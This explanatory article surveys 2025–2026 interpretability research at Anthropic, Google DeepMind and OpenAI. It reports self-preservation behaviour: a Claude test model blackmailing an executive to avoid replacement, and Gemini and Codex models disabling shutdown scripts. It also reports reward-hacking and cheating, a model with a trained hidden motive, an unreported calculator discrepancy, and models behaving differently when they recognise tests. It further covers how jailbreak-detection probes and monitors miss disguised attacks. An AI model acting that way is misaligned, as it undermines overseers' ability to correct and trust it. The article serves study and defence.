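The Anthropic team initially sought a more complete understanding of language models. On its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, it set out to reverse-engineer them into computer programs that people can understand. On its current research page, Anthropic describes mapping internal mechanisms as the team's early work and says the team now increasingly applies its methods to real models to understand how they think and why they behave as they do.

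The page gives no reason for the change, but Amodei had already suggested a plausible one. He wrote that even if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model, they would still have to work out how to use that knowledge to reduce risk. Anthropic has continued the mapping, and the preliminary results in its *Circuits Updates* (2026), published in June, include a new kind of sparse autoencoder. But the three 2026 studies that Anthropic features all use partial methods to explain the behaviour of commercial models, without trying to list everything in them.

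### Steering with "desperate"

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character experiencing that emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations for each emotion. Subtracting the average across all the emotions left a direction, or vector, specific to each one. They also removed the main patterns of variation in the model's activations on emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of anything unrelated to emotion.

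The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user says they have taken Tylenol for back pain, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active as the stated dose rises to dangerous levels, even though only the number in the message changes.

To test whether the vectors affect what the model does, the researchers had it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, the model would then choose that activity about 77% of the time over one that had been rated equally. Steering with "hostile" lowered ratings by 303 points.

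The effects extended to misbehaviour. In one set of tests, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* reports that an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Steering with "desperate" raised that rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. Steering affected cheating in the same way on programming tasks that had no honest solution. Sometimes the model's written reasoning was composed and methodical even as it cheated more, so someone reading it would have had no warning.

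These results fit Amodei's idea of a check-up, because one measurement is relevant to several kinds of misconduct. Anthropic suggests tracking the "desperate" vector as an early warning. But the vector also activates when the model reads about someone else's desperation, including in the executive's emails about his affair. A monitor that used it could raise a false alarm whenever a customer wrote about an eviction notice, unless it could identify whose emotion the model was representing.

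Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their findings do not imply Claude feels anything. They found no emotional state that persists in the activations from one token to the next, and suspect that the vectors reflect some quirks of the stories. As with the bridge feature, the stronger evidence that the "desperate" vector matters in ordinary use has to come from observing the model without steering. The vector's activation also rose in that setting as the model decided to blackmail the executive.

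### Turning activations into sentences

Sofroniew and colleagues had to choose their 171 words in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published a method in May that needs no such list. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations for one token and writes a description of a few hundred tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training reduces the error:

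loss = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the list of activations, V(h) is the description, and R turns the description back into activations. A description that omits something important should make the reconstruction worse.

As with a sparse autoencoder, the loss has no term for whether the descriptions are true, or even readable English. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that produced the activations. After this step, the reconstructions accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and later training raised this to between 60% and 80%. The two copies could still have developed a private code, so the researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is good evidence that they depend mostly on the ordinary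 meaning of the text.

Descriptions can convey meaning but often include false details, such as quotations that are not in the passage, and this did not improve with training. People can check these details against the passage, but they have no equivalent way to check a claim about what the model was "thinking". The researchers give more weight to themes that recur over several tokens and look for confirmation by other methods.

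The researchers did this with a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, even where the prompt gave little reason to. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples. This is a good argument for a broad method, since nobody would have thought to build a probe for whether Claude believed that a user writing in English was Russian.

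In another case, the researchers asked Claude for a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and registered the conflict only as it answered, with no earlier plan to deceive. An attribution graph, the kind drawn in circuit tracing, supported the first point by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. In both cases, people had noticed the odd behaviour before they looked inside the model.

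Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which can change how it behaves. They sampled 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and counted a response as aware if any of the descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but in under 1% of ordinary conversations. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test.

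The researchers advise using these figures only for comparison, because the choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary. In the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than Claude had expressed in writing, because the sampled tokens mostly missed the relevant passage. A model can also recognise the format of a famous benchmark without behaving differently, so the 26% does not measure how many results awareness distorted.

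The experiment closest to Amodei's check-up used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Anthropic's researchers had trained it to exploit errors in the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. AI agents then investigated the model without access to its training data. Agents with natural language autoencoders identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for agents without them, even when those agents had other interpretability tools.

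That is a large relative improvement, but the best-equipped agents still failed at least 85% of the time. They also had help that a real investigator would lack, because the researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for the motive. Autoencoders trained at a later layer described individual habits but not the motive behind them. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it might have drawn on its own knowledge of the reward model's errors instead of reading it from the activations. Developers would have that knowledge in a real audit too, because they would also start from the suspect model. This possibility makes a description weaker evidence of what the model was "thinking" at a given token, though still useful evidence of what it had learned.

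The method also requires a lot of computation. It generates about 500 tokens for every token it examines, which makes it impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, let alone everything a model processes during training.

### Words the model is ready to use

The third study uses a simpler reading method. Gurnee and colleagues described it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens translates activations into a ranked list of words that the model is ready to use, whether or not it goes on to use them:

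scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

The matrix J estimates how small changes in the activations h at one layer affect the activations at the end of the network, for the current token and later ones. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to keep what is common to many situations, because the effect on a single prompt would partly reflect how the model was about to use a concept there. The rest of the formula is the model's usual way of choosing a token, in which "norm" rescales the result, W scores every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

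Each word in the vocabulary thus has its own direction in the activations. The researchers use the name J-space for the patterns that combine a few of these directions at a time. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space holds a few dozen concepts at once and accounts for less than a tenth of the model's activity.

When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the lens's list although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. It is a hidden middle step, as in the Dallas question. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. They also replaced the "France" pattern with "China" in questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan, so all four answers depended on the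 same stored concept.

When researchers removed the contents of the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and found facts in passages about as well as before, but its success at reasoning in several steps fell almost to zero. The researchers compare the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, a theory in neuroscience in which the brain broadcasts a small amount of information to many specialised systems. They acknowledge important differences, including that the brain sustains its workspace through recurrent loops, while Claude's develops in a single pass through the network. Anthropic takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

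The most important result for safety tests is that the released version of Sonnet 4.5 may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. It never chose blackmail in the email scenario, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Suppression might also have disturbed the model in other ways, so the result is better evidence about how far to trust the model's perfect score than about what it would do in a real office.

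The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and nobody knows what determines which concepts enter the J-space. Well-practised skills can also bypass the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", Claude named the wrong language but continued a Spanish passage in fluent Spanish. A harmful habit could conceivably work the same way and leave little trace. In one encouraging test, though, the J-space of a model trained to sabotage code contained "secretly" and "fraud" even when the model wrote ordinary-looking code for ordinary requests.

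Gurnee and colleagues also used their findings to train a model. They taught it what to write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles, but did not train its behaviour in the task itself. The model still became more honest, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Removing those patterns largely reversed the improvement. This result supports their account of how the model reasons, but it complicates Amodei's rule that interpretability should remain an independent test, because the training changed the lens's readings even though it did not use them. If Anthropic trained a commercial model this way, finding "honest" in its J-space would be less convincing evidence that the model was honest.

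### How close Anthropic is to the 2027 goal

In an October 19, 2026 update to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, its published list of safety goals, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of how it assesses alignment. It said that all recent system cards, the documents that report a model's tests and risks at release, include evidence from interpretability. In the same update, Anthropic retired the goal that included this work, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", in its current form. The constitution is Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave.

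Anthropic wrote that it wanted more time to consider which goals are most effective for alignment. It had also stopped routinely running a separate review of training data, because the review found nothing that existing checks had missed. Nothing in the entry suggests that interpretability had failed, but none of the five dated goals that remain on the public roadmap mentions it, so the 2027 target has not been replaced there.

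The system cards are evidence that Anthropic uses these tools, which is a change since Amodei's essay. But the 2027 goal is about how often the tools find problems. The nearest published figure is the 12% to 15% from the experiment with the hidden motive, which tested one motive in one small, older model. Anthropic's own investigators might do better because they can also search the training data. In the same experiment, agents that could search the early training data often found the documents describing the reward model's errors almost immediately. Searching the data this way helps only if it contains documents related to the problem.

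Anthropic therefore looks far from the goal. Its tools can help explain a fault someone has noticed, and they sometimes reveal something the model did not write down, but nobody has shown that they reliably detect most problems. Showing this would take blind tests on many more models with planted faults. At the time of the update, Anthropic had about ten weeks left if "by 2027" means before the year begins, or a little over fourteen months if it means by the end of the year. The three studies appeared within about three months of one another, so progress could be quick, but Amodei's range of 2030 to 2035 looks more realistic. In the same roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its AI systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027.

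## Google DeepMind's position: solve specific safety problems with partial understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, an even more ambitious goal than Amodei's brain scan, but has given this up. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, and his colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that they now work on specific problems on the way to safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They expect to make progress on these problems without understanding most of what happens inside a model.

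Nanda had already lost faith in the ambitious version of interpretability when the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025. He did not expect any field of safety research to show for certain that a model is not deceptive, but he thought that finding deceptive models with medium reliability would be very helpful. The earlier arithmetic supports his view, because a flag can be informative even if the check misses most misaligned models, as long as the developer knows the check's error rates.

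### How the team runs a project

A project usually starts from a distant goal, which the team calls a North Star, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Researchers can't experiment on future models, so they choose a proxy task, which stands in for the goal and can be measured on today's models. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, steering, training a probe, or reading the model's chain of thought (the text it writes before its answer). They develop more complicated methods only if those fail.

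The team worked this way when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes prevented its own shutdown. The model was solving maths problems on a computer when it learned that the machine would shut down before it had finished. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. Their distant goal was to tell whether alarming behaviour comes from a bad aim or an innocent cause. The proxy task was to explain this case well enough to predict which change to the prompt would stop the behaviour.

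Senthooran Rajamanoharan, a member of the team, began by reading Gemini's chain of thought. Gemini had written that it could not finish its ten problems if the machine shut down, and sometimes that the script might be a puzzle its operator wanted it to solve. He suspected that two conflicting instructions had caused the resistance. The chain of thought could not prove this, because the reasons models write sometimes differ from what drives their answers. The researchers tested the idea by telling Gemini that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, and it stopped resisting. Nanda told Wiblin that it complied even when they said they would delete it and replace it with a better model. If self-preservation had caused the resistance, that threat should have made it stronger.

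The researchers stopped there, without needing to examine Gemini's activations. Their explanation may not apply to every model, since the research organisation Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even after the same clarification. Gemini's output had also described the situation as artificial, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in real use.

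When a project starts from curiosity, the team explores for a limited time, ideally two weeks, then looks for a task that could prove its ideas wrong. In one project the team supervised, researchers compared a model's predictions before and after it was trained to reason. The largest differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the model goes back over its work. This suggested the training had largely taught the model when to use skills it already had. To test this, the researchers had the original model write the text and used the trained one only to decide when to go back over the work. The combination recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance.

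Proxy tasks can also mislead researchers. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how a proxy task could differ from the goal, and to replace the task when it does.

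### Why the team changed course

The team had found that its tools left out too much. Autoencoders still reconstruct activations imperfectly, and Google DeepMind sees no sign that the error will disappear. Larger autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones missed, so at least part of the error is meaningful.

Experiments that remove part of a model can also give the wrong answer because of self-repair, in which other parts of the network compensate for the missing part. In the invented Dallas example, "Texas" supplied 6 of the 10 points in favour of "Austin". If a later part of the model supplied 5 new points when researchers removed "Texas", the total would fall only to 9, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that "Texas" had hardly mattered.

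Meanwhile, the behaviour researchers most want to explain has become more complicated, because models now carry out long tasks as agents, using tools and writing long chains of thought. A model chooses each token partly at random, and that token becomes part of its input, so the cause of an action may lie thousands of tokens earlier, with many random choices in between. Standard interpretability methods often fail to explain such behaviour.

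The same progress has given researchers better things to study. Before 2025 they had seen little sign that models behaved differently when they recognised a test, but by autumn 2025 Anthropic had to steer Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising its tests. Researchers can also test their methods on models with planted goals, as Anthropic did with Claude Haiku 3.5. The team's impression is that networks contain some readable structure, which explains the main factors in their behaviour, and many minor, messy rules that also affect performance. Nearly all of the field's successes have come from studying the readable part.

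Google DeepMind describes ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several. It doesn't call the work useless or want researchers to stop, but it argues that one more researcher would probably do more good on a measurable safety problem. It also wants ambitious projects to be judged by what people can do with the results. The team denies that it changed course to prove its usefulness to Google. Outsiders can't verify that, but the team did have a scientific reason to change, because its main tool had just performed worse than a much simpler one.

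### Autoencoders against plain probes

The team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. In the first half of the year, it mainly tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately while using few features. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results of testing autoencoders on a practical task.

The task was to detect when a user wanted help with something harmful, even if a jailbreak disguised the request, using the activations of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. One linear probe could use all the activations at one layer, while others could use only one or a few features from an autoencoder's dictionary. The researchers expected the restricted probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A probe with thousands of inputs might pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, whereas one limited to a few meaningful concepts should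 rely on ideas like danger or violence.

They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some of the harmless prompts contained dangerous requests but changed the task, for example by asking the model only to repeat the text in capital letters.

The plain probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC (the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) of 0.999. Probes limited to one feature did not fit the training examples well. Probes with about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Further training of the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

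The autoencoder's output was missing some of the necessary information. When Smith and colleagues trained a plain probe on the reconstructed activations, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. If these figures are also AUROC, the probe went from ranking about one pair in 1,000 wrongly on unfamiliar prompts to about one in 20. An autoencoder can therefore appear accurate on familiar text and still lose information that a safety tool needs on unfamiliar text.

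The result is weaker evidence against the idea that models contain readable features. Harmful intent may be a blend of many concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would need many features to represent it. The researchers became less sure that a perfect autoencoder should have performed best.

Other results were mostly negative too. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match autoencoders on several tasks, but this is not independent confirmation, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote the paper. Apollo Research, a separate organisation, found plain probes better than autoencoders at detecting deception. Anthropic's researchers, however, found autoencoders slightly better at detecting misuse related to biology. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that autoencoders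 recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data where those features were known.

Smith and colleagues did not consider their own experiment decisive, but they thought that if autoencoders were the breakthrough many researchers had hoped for, it should have been easier to find an important task on which autoencoders outperformed other methods. The team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

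Autoencoders were still useful for finding things that nobody was looking for. While preparing the experiment, the researchers noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by treating a question mark as a sign that a prompt was harmless. The researchers fixed this before comparing the methods, so the plain probe benefited from what they had found with the autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in datasets without using an autoencoder. In another project, researchers came across features that activate on people and things a model knows facts about. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer or claim not to know one.

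In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda concludes that autoencoders are good for finding possible explanations when researchers don't know what is happening, but that simpler methods work better for detecting or changing a concept they have already chosen.

### Gemma Scope 2 and the Gemini probes

Less than three weeks after explaining its change of course, the team released a new set of autoencoders, along with transcoders like those used in circuit tracing. The autoencoders cover every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, including the chat versions. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), making the tools involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. In the same announcement, Google DeepMind claims that the tools can help trace risks across a model's entire "brain", which is hard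 to reconcile with the team's own view of how much autoencoders miss.

Google DeepMind's more technical post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, repeats that basic research on autoencoders is a lower priority, but the team hopes other researchers will find them useful. Releasing trained autoencoders makes sense because they are still good for exploration but take a lot of compute to train.

Google uses probes, the method that performed best in the comparison, in its own products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A developer could have a second language model read every request, but this might double the cost of running the system. A probe adds very little cost because it uses activations that Gemini already computes.

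The main difficulty was very long prompts. A simple probe often scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and all other tokens score 0. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 5, but if someone attaches a million tokens of code, the average falls to about 0.001. The probe could use the highest-scoring token instead, but then a single odd token among a million could cause a false alarm.

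Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise for their further experiments. Their probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens, then uses the highest of these averages. They also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, to judge the same prompts:

| Method | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed | Overall error |
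|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 7.8% | 0.4% | 44.8% | 5.4% |
| Probe, highest ten-token average | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The overall error also covers other kinds of prompts, and it counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks because real attacks are rare. By this measure, the selected probe performs about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, the combination had a lower overall error than either did alone, although the uncertainty in these results is large.

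Google has since put probes based on this work into public versions of Gemini, but they are far from a complete defence. The selected probe missed more than 40% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and the researchers acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

These results also illustrate the team's warning about proxy tasks. In 2025, a plain probe had scored almost perfectly on unfamiliar prompts, but that test did not show that a probe that averaged its scores would miss 99% of attacks in long prompts.

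The Gemini probes are the clearest practical success of the new approach, but they explain very little, since a probe can detect a dangerous request without anyone knowing which concepts the probe relies on. Google DeepMind accepts this and classifies such work as using a model's internals rather than as interpretability. The team used to study internals only to understand models. Its work now has to do only one of the two, either use internals or help people understand models. That includes the probes and also the shutdown investigation, which explained Gemini's behaviour without looking inside the model. The team's research updates in 2026 still cover interpretability and related areas, but show no sign of a return to complete reverse-engineering. The team's success is therefore a stronger argument for employing interpretability researchers than for trying to understand models in depth.

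### Discoveries whose use appears late

A critic who commented on Google DeepMind's post argued that plans like this one steer researchers away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before working them out. If they had considered only projects likely to be useful within ten years, they might have worked on something else.

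The team concedes that this might be true, and its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. It wants some of the field to continue this research, but expects researchers to do too much of it anyway because they enjoy it. The team also says researchers can decide at the two-week limit whether to continue. Its reply depends on how many researchers already do each kind of work, which it admits is hard to judge.

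Some of the best evidence for the critic comes from the Google team's own post. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which the team considers unusually successful, finds measurable tasks useful for checking results but not much help in reaching them. In one project, the group's researchers started by asking what the "Assistant" that a chatbot plays really is. They spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that corresponded to it. They might never have found it if they had needed a proxy task from the start. The Google team replies that Lindsey's group is likely to come across something interesting because it has good judgement and early access to new models, and that most researchers have neither.

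Leo Gao of OpenAI, first author of the paper on GPT-4's autoencoder, defended the ambitious approach a few days after the Google post. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which gives his personal opinion, he argues that a detailed explanation can distinguish between hypotheses that fit the same outward behavior, such as that a model is scheming or that it isn't. He compares this to inspecting a program with a debugger as it runs, instead of guessing from messages added to its output.

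Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. The averaging probe's failure on long prompts is a small example. But Google's researchers found that failure by testing and fixed it by combining the scores differently, without first working out which concepts the probe used. Gao's argument is stronger for failures that tests would not reveal.

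Gao agrees with Google's team that researchers need measurable feedback, but thinks ambitious work can provide it. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with those that their explanations predict, and measure how much worse the model performs. They can also remove everything outside a supposed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. Gao writes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised, so researchers have to use weaker measures for now. He sees this as plenty of room for progress. Google's team would still want to know what people could do with a better score.

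Gao says a well-known circuit from 2022 involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while OpenAI can now explain similarly complex behaviour with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He offers this as evidence of progress but acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI trained new models to be easier to read instead of explaining an existing one.

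Another critic, commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, objected that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a perfect answer to one question would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. If Gao would settle for answers that are merely more reliable, the critic saw little reason to call his approach ambitious rather than pragmatic. The critic still wanted much of this research to continue, partly because it might apply to very different AI systems.

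Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the potential benefits justify trying. He proposes to start small by building a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and then use what people learn from it to build an interpretable GPT-2.

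## OpenAI's position: train models that are easier to understand and read their reasoning

Gao's plan for fully interpretable versions of GPT-1 and GPT-2 depends on a method that he and five colleagues at OpenAI published in November 2025. They train a new network with so few connections that people can trace them, instead of trying to interpret an ordinary network after training. The announcement, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), also explains the company's general view of interpretability.

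OpenAI counts as interpretability any method that helps people understand why a model produced an output. That includes reading a reasoning model's chain of thought, which OpenAI considers immediately useful because the text seems to be informative about behaviour such as deception. But it calls relying entirely on this "a brittle strategy" that may stop working over time. Mechanistic interpretability has been less useful so far and doesn't yet work on large models. OpenAI is developing it as a more durable method, because a complete explanation of a model's computations would rest on fewer assumptions. Nobody would have to trust that the written reasoning matches what drives the answer.

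### Training with almost every weight at zero

In an ordinary, or dense, network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models with a design similar to GPT-2's on Python code, but forced most of the weights to be zero. They started with a dense network and removed connections gradually. After each training step, they kept the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A removed weight could return if later training pushed it far enough from zero. At the sparsest setting, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

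This is meant to discourage superposition. A network that spreads one concept over many neurons needs many connections to write it and read it back. When connections are scarce, training favours giving each concept its own neurons.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, it must decide whether to follow a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string. For each task, an algorithm looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The algorithm removed parts of the network by freezing them at their average values, so that they no longer carried information about the current input. The remaining circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

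A circuit is sufficient if the model can still do the task when everything else is frozen, and necessary if the model does badly when only the circuit is frozen. Gao and colleagues' circuits met both conditions and were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python code equally well.

### How a small model closes a quotation mark

Text in Python can go in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. One sparse model picks the matching mark with a circuit of 12 parts and nine connections, all of which the researchers traced.

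In the model's first layer, one neuron activates on an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, attention uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the model predicts the next token.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector gives the opening mark a score of 5 and each of the four tokens after it a score of 0. Attention turns these scores into shares with a softmax, so the opening mark gets

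e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4e⁰) = 148 / 152 ≈ 97%.

If the mark was double, the other neuron's value there is +1, and about +0.97 reaches the end of the text, which favours a double mark. If it was single, about −0.97 reaches the end, which favours a single mark.

The circuit for closing brackets is a better test of whether the researchers understood the model. A flat list in Python ends with one bracket, while a list inside another list ends with two. The model should count how many brackets are still open, but the researchers found that it averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. If that is right, the model should fail in predictable ways. With invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15:

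| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with three stray brackets | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | Two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues tried both tricks, and both worked. The long list caused errors in the complete model as well as the isolated circuit, and also in dense models of similar ability. For this one task, Gao and colleagues met Sharkey and colleagues' demanding standard by using the mechanism to predict behaviour on unusual inputs.

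The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, though, and chose them because they looked simple. Each took about a day. The third, which tracks a variable's type, was only partly readable. They also thought the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing the task, and a safety team looking for an unknown fault would not have that knowledge.

### What readability costs

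For a model of a given size, removing more connections makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the model more capable, because those weights can be spread across more possible connections and each neuron has fewer nonzero ones. So OpenAI can in principle recover some of the lost capability by using a larger model.

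Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because they can't make efficient use of hardware designed for dense arithmetic. The researchers expect sparse networks never to approach the efficiency of dense ones, which rules out building a leading commercial model this way. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still gave this limit when the machine-learning conference ICML published the paper in 2026.

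In a post introducing *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao says his team's main hope is to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size. He thinks understanding even a model as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could greatly help in developing a theory of cognition. Such a model would help researchers understand commercial models only if both use similar mechanisms. The bracket trick worked on dense models, which is encouraging, but it concerns one simple behavior in small models.

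The researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at each stage. When the text contained a double quotation mark, they changed the sparse model's signal to indicate a single mark and sent the change across the bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to write a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

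Both experiments used a dense model with only four layers. Gao and colleagues suggest building a bridge for a narrow but important subject, such as deception, because explaining everything a leading model does would take too many resources. That would bring OpenAI closer to Google DeepMind's approach, which Gao has argued against as a plan for the whole field.

### Testing the circuits and the weights in 2026

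A small circuit that does a task may still be the wrong explanation of how the full model does it. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated OpenAI's experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. He worked in a research programme run by Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as OpenAI had found, though less consistently on one of his three tasks.

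Then he gave the algorithm a nonsensical task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a boy and "when" after one about a girl. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The corresponding sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts. The model had no reason to have learned the nonsense rule, so the algorithm must have built the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

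Another of Drori's tasks is to choose the pronoun in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where it refers to the first person. During pruning, the two people were always of opposite sex, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. In many runs the algorithm found only this shortcut. But the full model could not have been relying on it, because it also got 81% of sentences about two people of the same sex right. Someone who trusted the small circuit would have wrongly predicted that the model would fail on those sentences.

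Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but not necessarily the idea of training sparse models. He replaced deleted parts with zeros because this gave smaller circuits, and he suspects that using average values, as OpenAI did, would have given more faithful ones. His results still weaken the evidence from the 20 tasks, because a circuit can be enough to perform a task without being the one the model uses. They matter less for the bracket circuit, because Gao and colleagues confirmed predictions based on it in the complete model.

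Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied one weight at a time, which avoided the problem of isolating a circuit. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. One rule covered words such as "called" and "shouted". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, which had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect. Restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 25%. The rule also had to work on text that the language model had not seen.

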